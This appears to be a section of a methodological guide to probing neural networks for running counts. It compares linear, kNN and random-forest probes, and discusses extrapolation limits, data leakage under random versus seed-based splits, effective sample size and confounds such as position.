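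In one test, the researchers used recordings from 48 to 120 neurons per rat, made while the rats ran along a 1.6-metre track. They used CEBRA to reduce each 25-millisecond slice of activity to 32 numbers, from which they decoded the rat's position with a median error of 5.8 cm. When they trained CEBRA on shuffled labels, the error rose to 44.7 cm. This was no better than always guessing the middle of the track, which would give an error of about 40 cm if the rats spent equal time everywhere. In another test, on mice watching a film, kNN identified the current moment of the film better from CEBRA's compressed states than from the neural activity itself.

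The compression used position labels, so the 5.8 cm score reflects a trained nonlinear network and a kNN probe together. Anyone doing the same with a running count would have to treat the compression as part of the probe and fit it only on the training seeds.

### How a random-forest probe works

A random forest, as Leo Breiman described it in 2001, averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researcher grows each tree from the 4,800 training states of the 60-symbol task.

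1. Draw 4,800 states at random with replacement. About 63% of the original states appear at least once, some of them several times.
2. Pick a random subset of the activations, say 16 of the 256. For each one, try every threshold that divides the states into two groups, and keep the activation and threshold that leave the counts within each group most alike. For a regression tree this means the smallest total squared deviation from the group averages.
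3. Split each group again in the same way, with a fresh subset of activations each time, until the groups are very small or the tree reaches a set depth.
4. Store the average count of each final group, which is called a leaf.

She repeats this a few hundred times. A new state passes down every tree to a leaf, and the forest returns the average of the leaf values. A classification forest instead stores the share of each count in each leaf, and predicts the count with the highest average share across the trees. The resampling and the random subsets make the trees err in different ways, so averaging cancels part of the error.

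A random forest needs no feature scaling, because each split depends only on the order of the values. It can predict the count equally well from a unit that encodes the count itself, its square or its logarithm. It can also handle a unit whose activation rises and then falls as the count increases, by splitting on it twice.

A random forest is limited because each split tests a single activation. In the earlier example, where the count is spread thinly over 256 activations, reading one of them leaves an error of about five counts. A tree ten levels deep tests at most ten activations on the way to a leaf. Even a perfect combination of ten would have an error of about 1.6 counts and would give the exact count only a quarter of the time. Averaging many trees recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a forest is still an inefficient way to compute a sum.

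If we rotate the activation space so that the count direction lines up with the first activation, that activation rises by 3.2 per target against noise of 1, and a few well-placed splits on it come close to the linear probe's 89%. The rotation doesn't change the information in the states. It preserves every distance, so kNN with Euclidean distance gives the same predictions as before. Linear regression does too, because its weights rotate with the states. Of the three probes, only the forest depends on the choice of axes.

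The random subsets can still hinder the forest after the rotation. If each split considers 16 of 256 activations, the useful one has a one-in-16 chance of being included, and just over half of all ten-split paths never consider it. A researcher who suspects that a few units hold the count should let each split consider more activations.

Whether the axes are meaningful depends on the network. The gates of an LSTM or GRU act on each unit separately, so a single unit may well track the count. A transformer's layers receive the residual stream through weight matrices that can mix its activations freely, so there is less reason to expect a single activation to track the count.

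### A forest that fell behind on word forms

Li and Subramani ran the largest comparison of linear and forest probes, across 25 language models and six languages. From a word's hidden state in a sentence, they predicted its inflection (whether it is plural, past tense, superlative and so on) or its lemma (dictionary form). They fitted a ridge regression, a random forest of 50 to 200 trees, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that passes the state through a layer of 64 nonlinear hidden units before it predicts.

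In most languages, the linear probe and the MLP both predicted inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. The random forest's accuracy was 65% to 90% and fell in later layers. On their own, the forest's results would wrongly suggest that the models gradually lose information about inflection, since the linear probe still recovers it in later layers. The most likely explanation is that inflection lies along directions that don't match individual activations, and that the mismatch grows in later layers, although the study did not rotate the states to check.

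The researchers also ran control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label that a probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones. It was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and 0.2 to 0.4 for the forest in English. The forest was less accurate on the real labels, so its lower selectivity doesn't mean it memorised more. Selectivity was close to zero for lemmas, so even high accuracy there may come from memorised words.

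The lemma results are also hard to use because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of them. In the main results, the MLP is more accurate than the linear probe, especially in later layers, and the authors conclude that lemma information becomes less linear with depth. In a later analysis, the linear probe is ahead by 0.2 to 0.5 in every family of models. Both accounts can't be true of the same comparison. The random forest can't resolve the conflict because it wasn't fitted to lemmas. The researchers were training a separate forest for each class, which would have taken too much computation for thousands of lemmas.

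### Counts outside the training range

Neither kNN nor a standard random forest can predict a number outside the range of its training labels. kNN predicts either one training label or an average of several, and a forest averages leaf values, which are averages of training labels. If the largest training label is 10, neither probe can predict 11 for any state.

Suppose a network has one noise-free unit that rises by one at each target, and the probes are trained on counts from 1 to 10. When the true count is 15, the unit's value is also 15. The nearest stored states all have a count of 10, so kNN predicts 10. In every tree of the random forest, 15 is above the highest threshold, so it lands in the same leaf as the 10s. A linear regression has learned a weight of one, so it predicts 15.

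The linear probe is right only because the unit encodes the count linearly. If the unit stored the logarithm of the count, the best linear fit on counts from 1 to 10 would be $\hat{c} = -0.44 + 3.93 \ln c$. This fit has an $R^2$ of 0.91 on the training range but predicts 10.2 for a true count of 15.

| True count | 5 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, unit stores the count | 5 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
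| Linear regression, unit stores its logarithm | 5.9 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| kNN, either unit | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random forest, either unit | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A random forest trained on counts up to 10 cannot predict a higher number, so its predictions level off at 10 on longer sequences, just as they might if the network had stopped counting. Language models do lose count beyond some length, so a researcher may mistake the probe's limit for the network's. She can check by refitting the probe on states that cover the longer range. If the forest then separates 12 from 15, the network's states still differed between those counts.

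A milder version of the same problem occurs inside the range. If the highest training count is 10, a state with that count can have 9s among its neighbours but no 11s, so errors pull the average down. A gap in the middle does less harm. If 6 is missing from training, a kNN probe that averages equal numbers of 5s and 7s still returns 6, and a forest that averages its trees' predictions may do so when the trees disagree. A probe that takes a majority vote can't return 6.

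CEBRA used kNN to decode a rat's position on a track, and the rat visits the whole track during training. A running count has no upper limit and can exceed the values seen in training, so kNN is a riskier choice for counting than it was for CEBRA.

### Reading a disagreement between probes

When linear and nonlinear probes both succeed, the linear result is more informative because it shows that a single set of weights recovers the count. *RepProbe* argues that a linear probe on the last layer of a language model has no more power than the network itself, since the model's own output stage is also a linear map of that state (after rescaling). A good kNN score also shows that states with similar counts lie close together, so the count accounts for a sizeable part of how the states differ. If the nonlinear probe is only slightly better, the gain may come from unequal spacing between the counts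 or from a better choice of settings, so it would be rash to infer a second, nonlinear code.

When only the nonlinear probes succeed, the counts may lie on a curve, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable to predict. For the eleven counts on a full circle, ridge regression identified one correctly, whereas kNN identified all eleven. To see how the choice of variable matters, imagine a network that tracks two kinds of event and stores the target count with a plus sign if the last event was of the first kind and a minus sign if it was of the second. If both signs are equally common, a linear probe for the count does no better than predicting the mean. A kNN probe succeeds because it can learn that +4 and −4 both mean 4. If the researcher relabels the states with the signed count, the linear probe succeeds too. Other labels, and logistic regression, are therefore worth trying before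 calling a code nonlinear.

A less interesting explanation is that the probe looks up states from its training data. Suppose a network gave each distinct history its own random, unordered state. It would hold no count, but a kNN probe could still return the right count whenever a test history had also occurred in training. Lookup is even easier when neighbouring steps of the same sequence fall in both the training and test sets, which splitting by seed prevents.

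Even after the split, different seeds can produce identical histories in the training and test sets. In the 60-symbol task with 80 training seeds, about 78% of test histories at step 10 also occur at step 10 of some training sequence, because most histories that short contain no target or only one. The share falls to about 10% at step 30 and almost nothing by step 60. A kNN probe that scores well at step 10 and fails at step 60 may therefore be matching repeated histories rather than decoding a count. The researcher can check this by scoring only the test states whose histories never occur in training.

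**If only the linear probe succeeds**, the result is consistent with a weak signal spread over many activations, as in the example with 256 of them. The activations may still encode the count and the network may rely on it, so a failed kNN or forest probe is poor evidence that the count is missing.

However, the recording network, which stores each symbol in its own unit and never counts, produces the same pattern. If a finished sequence has six targets, its state differs in six units from a stored state with no targets, but in twelve units from a stored state with six targets in other places. The kNN probe therefore matches it to the state with no targets and tends to predict a count that is far too low, even though a linear probe is exact. When a linear probe is much more accurate than kNN, that is a reason to check whether the state only stores the items separately.

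All these readings assume that the probes receive the same activations. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, show how results can differ when they don't. They studied a network that predicts video of a room with sliding blocks and keeps its memory in a grid of cells. To locate blocks outside the camera's view, they fitted a linear probe with 1,282 parameters that reads one cell at a time, and a convolutional network with about 7 million parameters that reads the whole grid. The linear probe found 66% of these hidden blocks and the convolutional network found 89%. For blocks in view, both scored about 96%.

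The authors conclude that the larger probe computes part of the position itself when a block is out of view. They also acknowledge that, unlike the small probe, it can combine features nonlinearly and read neighbouring cells. Either difference could explain the 23-point gap. A counting study would have the same problem if it gave a forest the states at every position and a linear probe only the state at the last position.

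### Four probes on object counts

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, compared probes of different flexibility on the task of counting objects in a still image, which requires a total rather than a running count. They tested four vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words: InternVL2 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion. They made four sets of 1,170 images, each showing one to nine shapes on a white background, and varied whether the shapes and colours within an image were the same. They also used CountBench, a set of real photographs.

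The researchers fitted four probes to the state at the last token of the question. The two linear ones were a scalar probe, which regresses onto a single number, and a logistic regression. The other two were an MLP with 512 hidden units and a circular probe, which projects the state onto a plane and reads the count from the angle, with each count taking up a tenth of a turn.

On the synthetic images, the scalar probe could not decode the count reliably, especially in later layers. The circular probe, logistic regression and the MLP all exceeded 80% F1 and were nearly perfect on the larger Qwen model. The MLP did about as well as the other two, so its extra flexibility helped little.

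The paper's abstract attributes the result to "nonlinear probes", but logistic regression is linear in the activations. The result is better described as the failure of one linear probe, which forces all nine counts onto a single evenly spaced scale. The circular probe hints at the shape. Counts from 1 to 9 have to cover eight tenths of a turn, and a straight row of points never covers more than half a turn from any viewpoint, so the counts must curve through at least two dimensions. A kNN probe would probably have done well too, but the study didn't include one.

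These results don't show that the models count. The shapes had a fixed size, so images with more shapes had more coloured area, and a probe could predict the number of shapes from that area.

The team then used the probes to correct the models' answers. They trained four detectors to predict from the hidden state whether a model's answer was wrong. Two of them each compare a pair of probes, one trained on the true count and one on the model's own answer, and flag the answer when the probes' outputs differ. The third uses two jointly trained circular probes, and the fourth is an MLP. When a detector flags an answer, the system tells the model that its previous answer was definitely wrong and asks for the correct count. The model's weights stay the same.

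Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B on images with mixed colours and shapes, from 34.6% to 50.2%. Averaged over the four synthetic sets, the gains in percentage points for each detector were:

| Model | MLP | Logistic pair | Circular, joint | Circular pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| InternVL2-4B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
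| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The choice of model matters far more than the choice of probe, and the MLP is never the best probe. Asking again about every image, without a detector, did better than the detectors in seven of the 20 combinations of model and image set and tied in one. But this requires a second pass for every image. It also lowered InternVL2-1B's accuracy on two of the sets by telling the model that its correct answers were wrong.

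The correction also recovers little of the count information that the probes can decode. InternVL2-1B stayed below 36% on every synthetic set after correction. Anyone with labelled images could do much better by using the count probe's prediction as the answer. The detectors may also rely partly on a shortcut. The models make more mistakes on crowded images, and the authors suspect that detectors fitted to the vision part of the models merely recognise crowded scenes. Detectors fitted to the text part could do the same.

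El-Shangiti and colleagues also edited the hidden states of InternVL2-1B. They took the logistic probe's weights for the true count, subtracted its weights for the model's answer, and pushed the state in that direction. On the images with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength, while random directions of the same length didn't help. So the probe's weights give directions that can change the answer. But the researchers used the true count to choose the direction, so the gain doesn't show that the model had the right count available and failed to report it.

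## Dividing training and test data by seed

Researchers divide the data by seed so that all the states from one sequence go together into either the training set or the test set.

### Four kinds of seed

A probing study can contain four random processes, and authors call the number that fixes any of them a seed.

The *sequence seed* determines the symbols the network reads or, for an agent, the environment's layout and chance events. Varying it shows how well a readout works on new inputs. An agent that samples its actions can produce several episodes from one environment seed, and these should all go in the same set, training or test, because they share a layout. The same applies to several answers that a language model samples from one prompt.

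The *training seed* sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Results from one network, even on a thousand sequences, are evidence only about that network. To claim that networks of a certain design learn to encode a count, a researcher has to train several from different training seeds. Each network needs its own probe, because two networks can encode the count along different directions.

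The *probe seed* matters only if fitting the probe involves chance, as when a random forest resamples its states. Ridge regression has an exact solution and needs no seed. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a language model still has to write, which is a countdown rather than a running count. In their main comparisons, the average error differed by less than one token across three probe seeds. This shows that the fitting was reliable, but not that the probes work on new material. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to requests to count down was off by about 4 tokens on other countdowns and by 184 when the model counted up, yet the standard deviation over probe seeds was below 0.2 in both cases.

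The *split seed* determines which sequences go into the training set. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets it to zero, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* derives it from each task's name so that both of its language models get the same folds. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, and varying it shows how much the score depends on the split. But every split reuses the same sequences, so the variation in scores between splits understates how much the score would change on a new set of sequences.

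A probe's direction can also vary with the training data even when its score barely changes. The chain-of-thought study fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The standard deviation of the score across the five parts was typically about 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the two least similar weight vectors of a probe had a median cosine similarity of only 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, where 1 means the same direction. Researchers who plan to edit states along a probe's direction should therefore check how much it changes with different training sequences.

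Many scripts use a single number to seed the sequences, the network, the probe and the split. If the score changes with that number, nobody can tell which of the four caused the change.

### A high score without a count

Suppose a network's states hold only two things: a fingerprint, which is a random pattern that differs for every sequence but stays the same at all of its steps, and a smooth trace of the step number, stored in separate activations. The fingerprints of two sequences differ much more than the traces of nearby steps do. The network has not counted anything, and its states don't record which symbols were targets.

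Suppose a researcher pools the 6,000 states from 100 seeds, puts a random 80% in the training set, and fits a kNN probe with $k = 1$. For a test state at step 30, the closest possible matches are steps 29 and 31 of the same sequence. Each is in the training set with probability 0.8, so at least one of them is there with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. Neighbouring steps have the same count unless a target separates them, so the probe is right 90% of the time in these cases. If both neighbours are missing, it usually finds a state two steps away, which has the same count with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The expected exact match is therefore

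$$0.96 \times 0.9 + 0.04 \times 0.96 \times 0.81 + \dots \approx 0.90 .$$

The first and last steps have only one neighbour, but this hardly changes the average. The score depends mainly on how rare the targets are. With a target probability of 0.02, the same empty network would score about 0.98.

Now suppose she puts 80 whole sequences in the training set and 20 in the test set. No stored fingerprint matches a test sequence, so the probe picks the training sequence whose fingerprint happens to be closest. That sequence has a stored state at every step, so the nearest one is at the same step as the test state. Its count is an independent draw from the same distribution. The two counts agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities of each count, and averaging over the steps gives

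$$\frac{1}{60}\sum_{t=1}^{60}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\left[\binom{t}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{\,t-k}\right]^2 \approx 0.23 .$$

The agreement is 0.82 at step 1, when almost every sequence still has a count of zero, and falls to 0.12 at step 60. Guessing the most common count at each step would be right about 30% of the time. The probe does worse because it copies the count of a randomly chosen sequence, which is often not the most common count.

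The score of 0.90 is possible because the sequence's identity and the step together determine the count. Once the probe has been trained on labelled examples from a sequence, it can look up the count at any nearby step without counting.

A linear probe can also use the fingerprint. The count's variance over all states is 5.74, of which about 3.00 comes from the average rise with each step, 1.85 from sequences that run above or below the average throughout, and 0.90 from changes within a sequence. With 100 sequences and enough activations, a linear probe can learn a separate constant for each fingerprint. If the trace is linear in the step, the probe's $R^2$ is about 0.84 on a random split and at most 0.52 on a seed split.

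Leakage can also distort a comparison between probes. On the random split, the linear probe would predict the exact count only about 40% of the time, against 90% for kNN. A researcher might conclude that the network stores the count on a curve, when it doesn't store the count.

### Which states belong together

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. They drew on 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Eleven of the 41 reviews on that list mention dependence between training and test data,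 which is the problem in the fingerprint example. In one case, researchers trained and tested on different tissue images from the same patients, although they wanted to make predictions for new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. A random split would be appropriate for a probe meant to fill in missing labels within sequences it has already seen. But a claim that a network encodes a running count is about any sequence of a given kind, so the test sequences have to be new.

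The unit to group by depends on where the data come from. The chain-of-thought study groups by question, and its 1.77 million Llama states per layer come from only 9,120 questions. *RepProbe* groups video clips by source video. *Chameleon* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups by episode. It trains a robot policy on tasks that require memory, including a shell game and a task where the robot must keep track of which seasonings it has already added. A linear probe reads the remembered information from the policy's memory at moments when the current view doesn't reveal the right choice. No episode appears in both the probe's training and test sets, although one episode can supply several states to the same set.

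Grouping by seed is not enough if different seeds produce the same input. Among 100 random 60-symbol sequences, the chance of finding any identical pair is only about 3%. With 10-symbol sequences, about 680 of the 4,950 pairs would be identical. A deterministic network produces the same states for identical inputs, so splitting by seed would put exact copies in both the training and test data. The researcher can remove the duplicates or assign all copies of an input to the same side. Keeping copies together preserves the natural frequency of short sequences without targets.

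If each input is a string of identical items, only its length varies and the seed has no effect, so the data should be split by unique input instead. In the counting dataset that Merzouk and colleagues used, the prompt asks the model to count up to a number from 0 to 300. The training and evaluation sets each have 301 items covering that range, so every evaluation prompt probably has a counterpart in the training set. If so, the probe's low error is weak evidence of how well it would work on unseen totals.

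Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probes language models for conflicts between a supplied text and what the model has memorised. Its examples come in pairs, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other, which is nearly identical but has the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24% with a random split, well below chance, but rose to 56% when the study split by pair. Counting studies also use pairs, such as two sequences that differ in one symbol and therefore in their totals. A probe trained on one sequence will tend to get the other's total wrong by one.

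Random splits sometimes do little harm. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models long strings from random processes with hidden states. They probed for the belief state, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after reading the string so far. The median of the best $R^2$ values was 0.986 with a random split of positions, 0.970 when the training and test positions formed separate blocks, and 0.976 on held-out sequences. One family of processes was an exception at some settings.

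Leakage could have raised the score only slightly in that study, because the readout worked almost perfectly on new sequences. The training set also held only a random 20% of the positions, so a test position had an immediate neighbour in it only 36% of the time. The fingerprint network, by contrast, had nothing for a probe to read, and a neighbour was almost always available. A researcher can't know in advance which case she has, so a high score from a random split doesn't show that a probe works on new sequences. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) reports $R^2$ values of 0.91 and 0.88 from a split that puts overlapping windows of the same sequence in both the training and test sets. The paper calls the estimate optimistic and does not treat it as evidence that the probe works across sequences.

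### Fitting and choosing without the test seeds

Keeping each sequence entirely in the training or test data prevents the most obvious leak, but test data can still influence a probe if it is used to make choices before the final scoring. A sound procedure for 100 sequence seeds is as follows.

1. Remove duplicate inputs, or give all copies the same group label.
2. Assign 60 seeds to training, 20 to validation and 20 to testing, and leave the test seeds alone until the last step.
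3. Calculate the means and standard deviations for scaling, and any principal components, from the training seeds only. Apply the same transformation to the other states.
4. Fit a probe for each candidate layer, penalty, number of neighbours or tree depth. Choose the settings that score best on the validation seeds.
5. Refit the scaling, the components and the probe on the 80 training and validation seeds with the chosen settings, and score the result once on the test seeds.

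Scaling on all 100 seeds (step 3) usually changes the averages only slightly and uses no labels, so it is unlikely to make a probe appear to find a count that isn't there. Selecting the activations that correlate best with the count (step 4) is much riskier, because with enough activations some will match the test labels by chance. Kapoor and Narayanan list both as forms of leakage, and fitting every step on the training seeds alone avoids both. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses only the training data in each fold to standardise the activations, keep 16 principal components and fit a logistic regression. It also uses a single state per question, which removes any dependence between states of the same question.

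A fixed validation set bases the choice of settings on just 20 seeds, while nested cross-validation uses 80. The researcher divides the 100 seeds into five outer folds of 20 and holds out one at a time. She divides the other 80 seeds into four inner folds, tries each setting by training on three and scoring on the fourth in turn, and keeps the setting with the best average. Then she refits the probe on all 80 seeds and scores it on the outer fold. After five rounds, every seed has served once as test data, and no probe's settings were chosen using its own test seeds.

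The chain-of-thought study chooses among eight penalties in this way but reports scores for fixed layers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) chooses the layer and the penalty together inside each outer training fold. The paper correctly describes its result as an estimate for the whole procedure, because the five rounds may choose five different layers and the average score doesn't belong to any one of them. If the researcher then fits one probe on all 100 seeds, perhaps to edit hidden states, no unused seeds are left to score it on. The chain-of-thought study also fits probes on all the questions of a task, but it scores them only on other tasks.

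### What 1,200 test states are worth

Twenty test seeds supply 1,200 states, but the probe's successes and failures on them are not independent. If a probe is one too low at step 20 of a sequence, it will often still be too low at step 21. Suppose each seed supplies $m$ states, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the scores of two states from the same seed, where a score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The variance of the overall accuracy is then larger than for independent states by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. A test set of $n$ states therefore carries as much information about accuracy as

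$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent states. With 60 states per seed and a correlation of 0.5, this gives $1{,}200 / 30.5 \approx 39$.

If the probe's exact match is 60%, the 95% interval is about 3 percentage points either way when the states are treated as independent, but about 15 points either way with an effective sample of 39. Adding more states per seed would barely narrow the interval, because at a correlation of 0.5 twenty seeds can never be equivalent to more than 40 independent states. Using more seeds would narrow it much more, even with the same total number of states. Six well-spaced states from each of 200 seeds also make 1,200 states, but at the same correlation they are equivalent to about 343 independent ones, and probably more, since errors at distant steps are less correlated.

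The small effective sample also means that choosing a layer by its test score inflates the reported accuracy more. If 36 layers were equally accurate and their errors independent, the best of them would score about 2.1 standard errors above the true accuracy. That is 3 percentage points if the 1,200 states are independent, but about 17 with an effective sample of 39. The real inflation would be smaller because errors at neighbouring layers tend to coincide.

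The researcher can compute an interval that accounts for the correlation without estimating it. She draws 20 test seeds at random with replacement, includes all 60 states each time a seed comes up, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. This method, the cluster bootstrap, preserves the dependence within each sequence. With only 20 seeds, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow. The method also treats the probe as fixed. To include uncertainty from training, she would also have to resample the training seeds and refit the probe each time, keeping all copies of a resampled seed in the same inner fold.

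Comparisons between probes must also allow for the dependence between states from the same sequence. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) calculate how much data a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart. They judge the difference with McNemar's test, which uses the test items that only one of the two probes gets right and treats those items as independent. With 60 states from each sequence, the test would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. A safer method is to calculate the difference in accuracy for each test seed, then flip the signs of these 20 differences at random many times. The real average difference is convincing if random flipping rarely produces one as large. Merzouk and colleagues use this kind of test to show that their probe's estimate of the remaining length jumps when a model writes "Wait". Their 55 cases come from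 45 answers, so they flip the signs of cases from the same answer together.

Zhu and colleagues also calculate that 40,000 independent training samples would keep a logistic probe on 4,096 activations within 5 percentage points of the best possible one, but they miscount the possible probes. The probe has 4,097 weights with $2^{32}$ possible values each, and they multiply these two numbers instead of raising $2^{32}$ to the power 4,097. With the correct count, the same formula would require about 73 million samples. Bounds of this kind are very pessimistic, and the sizes they recommended did give their comparisons enough statistical power, so their method may still be useful as a rule of thumb. However, it applies to independent samples, and 4,800 training states from 80 seeds are not all independent.

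The problem also affects the small test sets common in work on agents. Guo and colleagues' memory probe was right on 25 of 30 shell-game states (83.3%). Even if all 30 came from separate episodes, the 95% interval would run from about 66% to 93%. For the seasoning task, accuracy was 98.5% on 270 states. If each episode supplied three of those states, and scores within an episode had a correlation of 0.5, the 270 states would be equivalent to 135 independent ones, which is still ample for such a high score.

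### New seeds, lengths, counts and items

A seed split tests whether a readout works on new sequences of the same kind. The test sequences have the same length, range of counts and target symbol as the training sequences, so a good score doesn't show that the readout would still work if any of these changed. Testing each of those changes requires separate test data.

| Test data | Example in the 60-symbol task | Claim it tests |
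|---|---|---|
| New seeds | 20 held-out sequences | The readout works on new sequences of the same kind |
| New lengths, familiar counts | 120 symbols, target probability 0.05, scored from step 61 | The readout works at steps it was not fitted to |
| New counts, familiar lengths | 60 symbols, target probability 0.2, scored above the highest training count | The readout extends to larger numbers |
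| New item types | A different symbol as the target | The readout does not depend on which item the network counts |

Doubling the length of the sequences would raise the expected total from 6 to 12, which would mix two of these tests. If the probe then failed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the new steps or the new counts were responsible. To test new steps, she can halve the target probability when she doubles the length, which keeps the expected total at 6. To test higher counts, she can keep the original length and double the target probability. Both changes alter how densely the targets occur, so she should first check that the probe still works at each new density on steps and counts it was fitted to. A failure on larger counts may also come from the probe itself. For example, a random forest's predictions level off at the highest count in its training data.

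To test the probe on a new count within the original range, such as 6, a researcher should remove every state with that count from the training data. The 6s used for testing should come from the test seeds, so that both the count and the sequence are new. If they came from the training sequences, the probe would already have been trained on the states just before and after them. Splitting each sequence into an early training block and a late test block is no substitute. A running count never falls, so the late block would test new steps and higher counts at once, on a sequence already used in training.

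Probes can score much lower on new material than on new groups of the same kind. In the chain-of-thought study, the average score was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen on new questions from the same task, but 0.66 and 0.63 on other tasks. Merzouk and colleagues found a sharper drop for some of their probes. Probes trained on counting up or down beat a constant guess in only 2 of 28 tests on other datasets, compared with 29 of 44 for probes trained on ordinary questions.

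The probe trained on countdowns failed on the closely related task of counting up. Its average error when Llama counted up was 184 tokens, worse than the 118 tokens that a constant guess would have given. The probe had probably learned to read the number the model had just written. A larger number means that more text remains in a countdown, but less when the model counts up. Holding out more countdown seeds or prompts could not have revealed this problem, because the written number and the remaining length always fall together in a countdown.

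## Position, elapsed time and other quantities that rise with the count

Splitting the data by seed ensures that the test sequences are new, but position relates to the count in the same way in new and old sequences. A probe on the imagined position network, which stores only the step number, would therefore score about as well on new seeds as on old ones. Adding more seeds would only make the estimate of that score more precise.

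### How much position alone explains

Let $p$ be the probability that a symbol is a target and $T$ the length of the sequence. Someone who knows only the step $t$ can do no better than predict the average count at that step, $pt$. The variance of the count over all pooled states is the sum of a part that this prediction captures and a part that it misses:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t) + p(1-p)\,\mathrm{E}[t].$$

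If every step from 1 to $T$ is equally common, the step number has a variance of $(T^2-1)/12$ and a mean of $(T+1)/2$. Dividing the captured part by the total gives

$$R^2_{\text{position}} = \frac{p(T-1)}{p(T-1) + 6(1-p)} .$$

Suppose each item in a 60-step sequence is independently a target with the same probability. Across all steps, position alone explains about 52% of the variance in the running count if that probability is 0.1, and about 91% if it is 0.5. If every item is a target, position explains all of the variance.

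| Target probability | 20 symbols | 60 symbols | 600 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Position predicts the count more closely in longer sequences, because the average rise in the count grows faster than the random variation around it. A reader therefore can't interpret a pooled $R^2$ of 0.9 without knowing how long the sequences were and how often the targets occurred.

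Exact match behaves differently from $R^2$. At a target probability of 0.5, rounding the position-based prediction gives the true count for only about 18% of the pooled states, while the best guess at 0.1 is right for about 30%. The difference arises because the counts at each step are spread over more values at 0.5. A probe that reads position would produce a high $R^2$ and a low exact match, but so would a probe of a network that keeps an imprecise count.

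### Strings of identical items

When every item is a target, as in Dai and Fan's strings of identical items, the count at step $t$ is $t$. A network that counts items then holds the same number at every step as one that measures string length, so no probe can distinguish them. Dai and Fan also built mixed sequences in which count and length vary independently, and in these they found separate readouts for the two along nearly orthogonal directions.

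Adding one odd item to a list does little to help a probing study separate the count from the list's length. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) asks language models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, and in the same list with one apple replaced by a banana. The model's answer to the second list can show whether it ignored the banana, since the correct count is nine, not ten. But in a probing study that used lists of 1 to 60 items, with one odd item in half of them, length would still account for 99.9% of the variance in the count.

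Punctuation and formatting can also rise with the count. A list of eight items separated by commas has seven commas, so a network could track the commas instead of the items. In an experiment on counting characters, Shan and colleagues found that each occurrence adds two tokens to the model's chain of thought, so the running index rises with the length of the text so far. They acknowledge that their probing setup doesn't remove this cue. The probes still identified only 15% to 34% of the indices, depending on the layer, so having a cue available doesn't guarantee that a probe can use it.

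### Separating the count from position and pace

Distractors, which are items the network should not count, weaken the correlation between count and position. Varying the target rate between sequences weakens it further. If each 60-symbol sequence has its own target probability, drawn from anywhere between 0 and 1, position explains 41% of the variance in the count, compared with 91% when the probability is always 0.5.

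Varying the target probability between sequences makes that probability informative about the count. Even if the network kept no tally, a linear probe that could read only the position and the sequence's target probability would explain 84% of the variance in the count, and a probe that could multiply the two would explain 97%. The second probe's errors would still have a standard deviation of about 2.3 counts, so exact-match accuracy would reveal the lack of a tally more clearly than $R^2$.

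Scoring the probe at a single step controls for position but not for recent history. When the target probability is fixed, the number of targets among the last $w$ symbols explains a fraction $w/t$ of the variance in the count at step $t$. A probe on a network that stores only the last ten symbols would therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.33 at step 30 and 1 at step 10.

In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a state space model, a kind of recurrent network, to count laps of a simulated track, raising its count at a landmark. Lap lengths and pauses varied at random, so different episodes had reached different laps at the same time step. To probe the network, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to half the episodes at a single time step, and it separated the laps almost perfectly on the other half.

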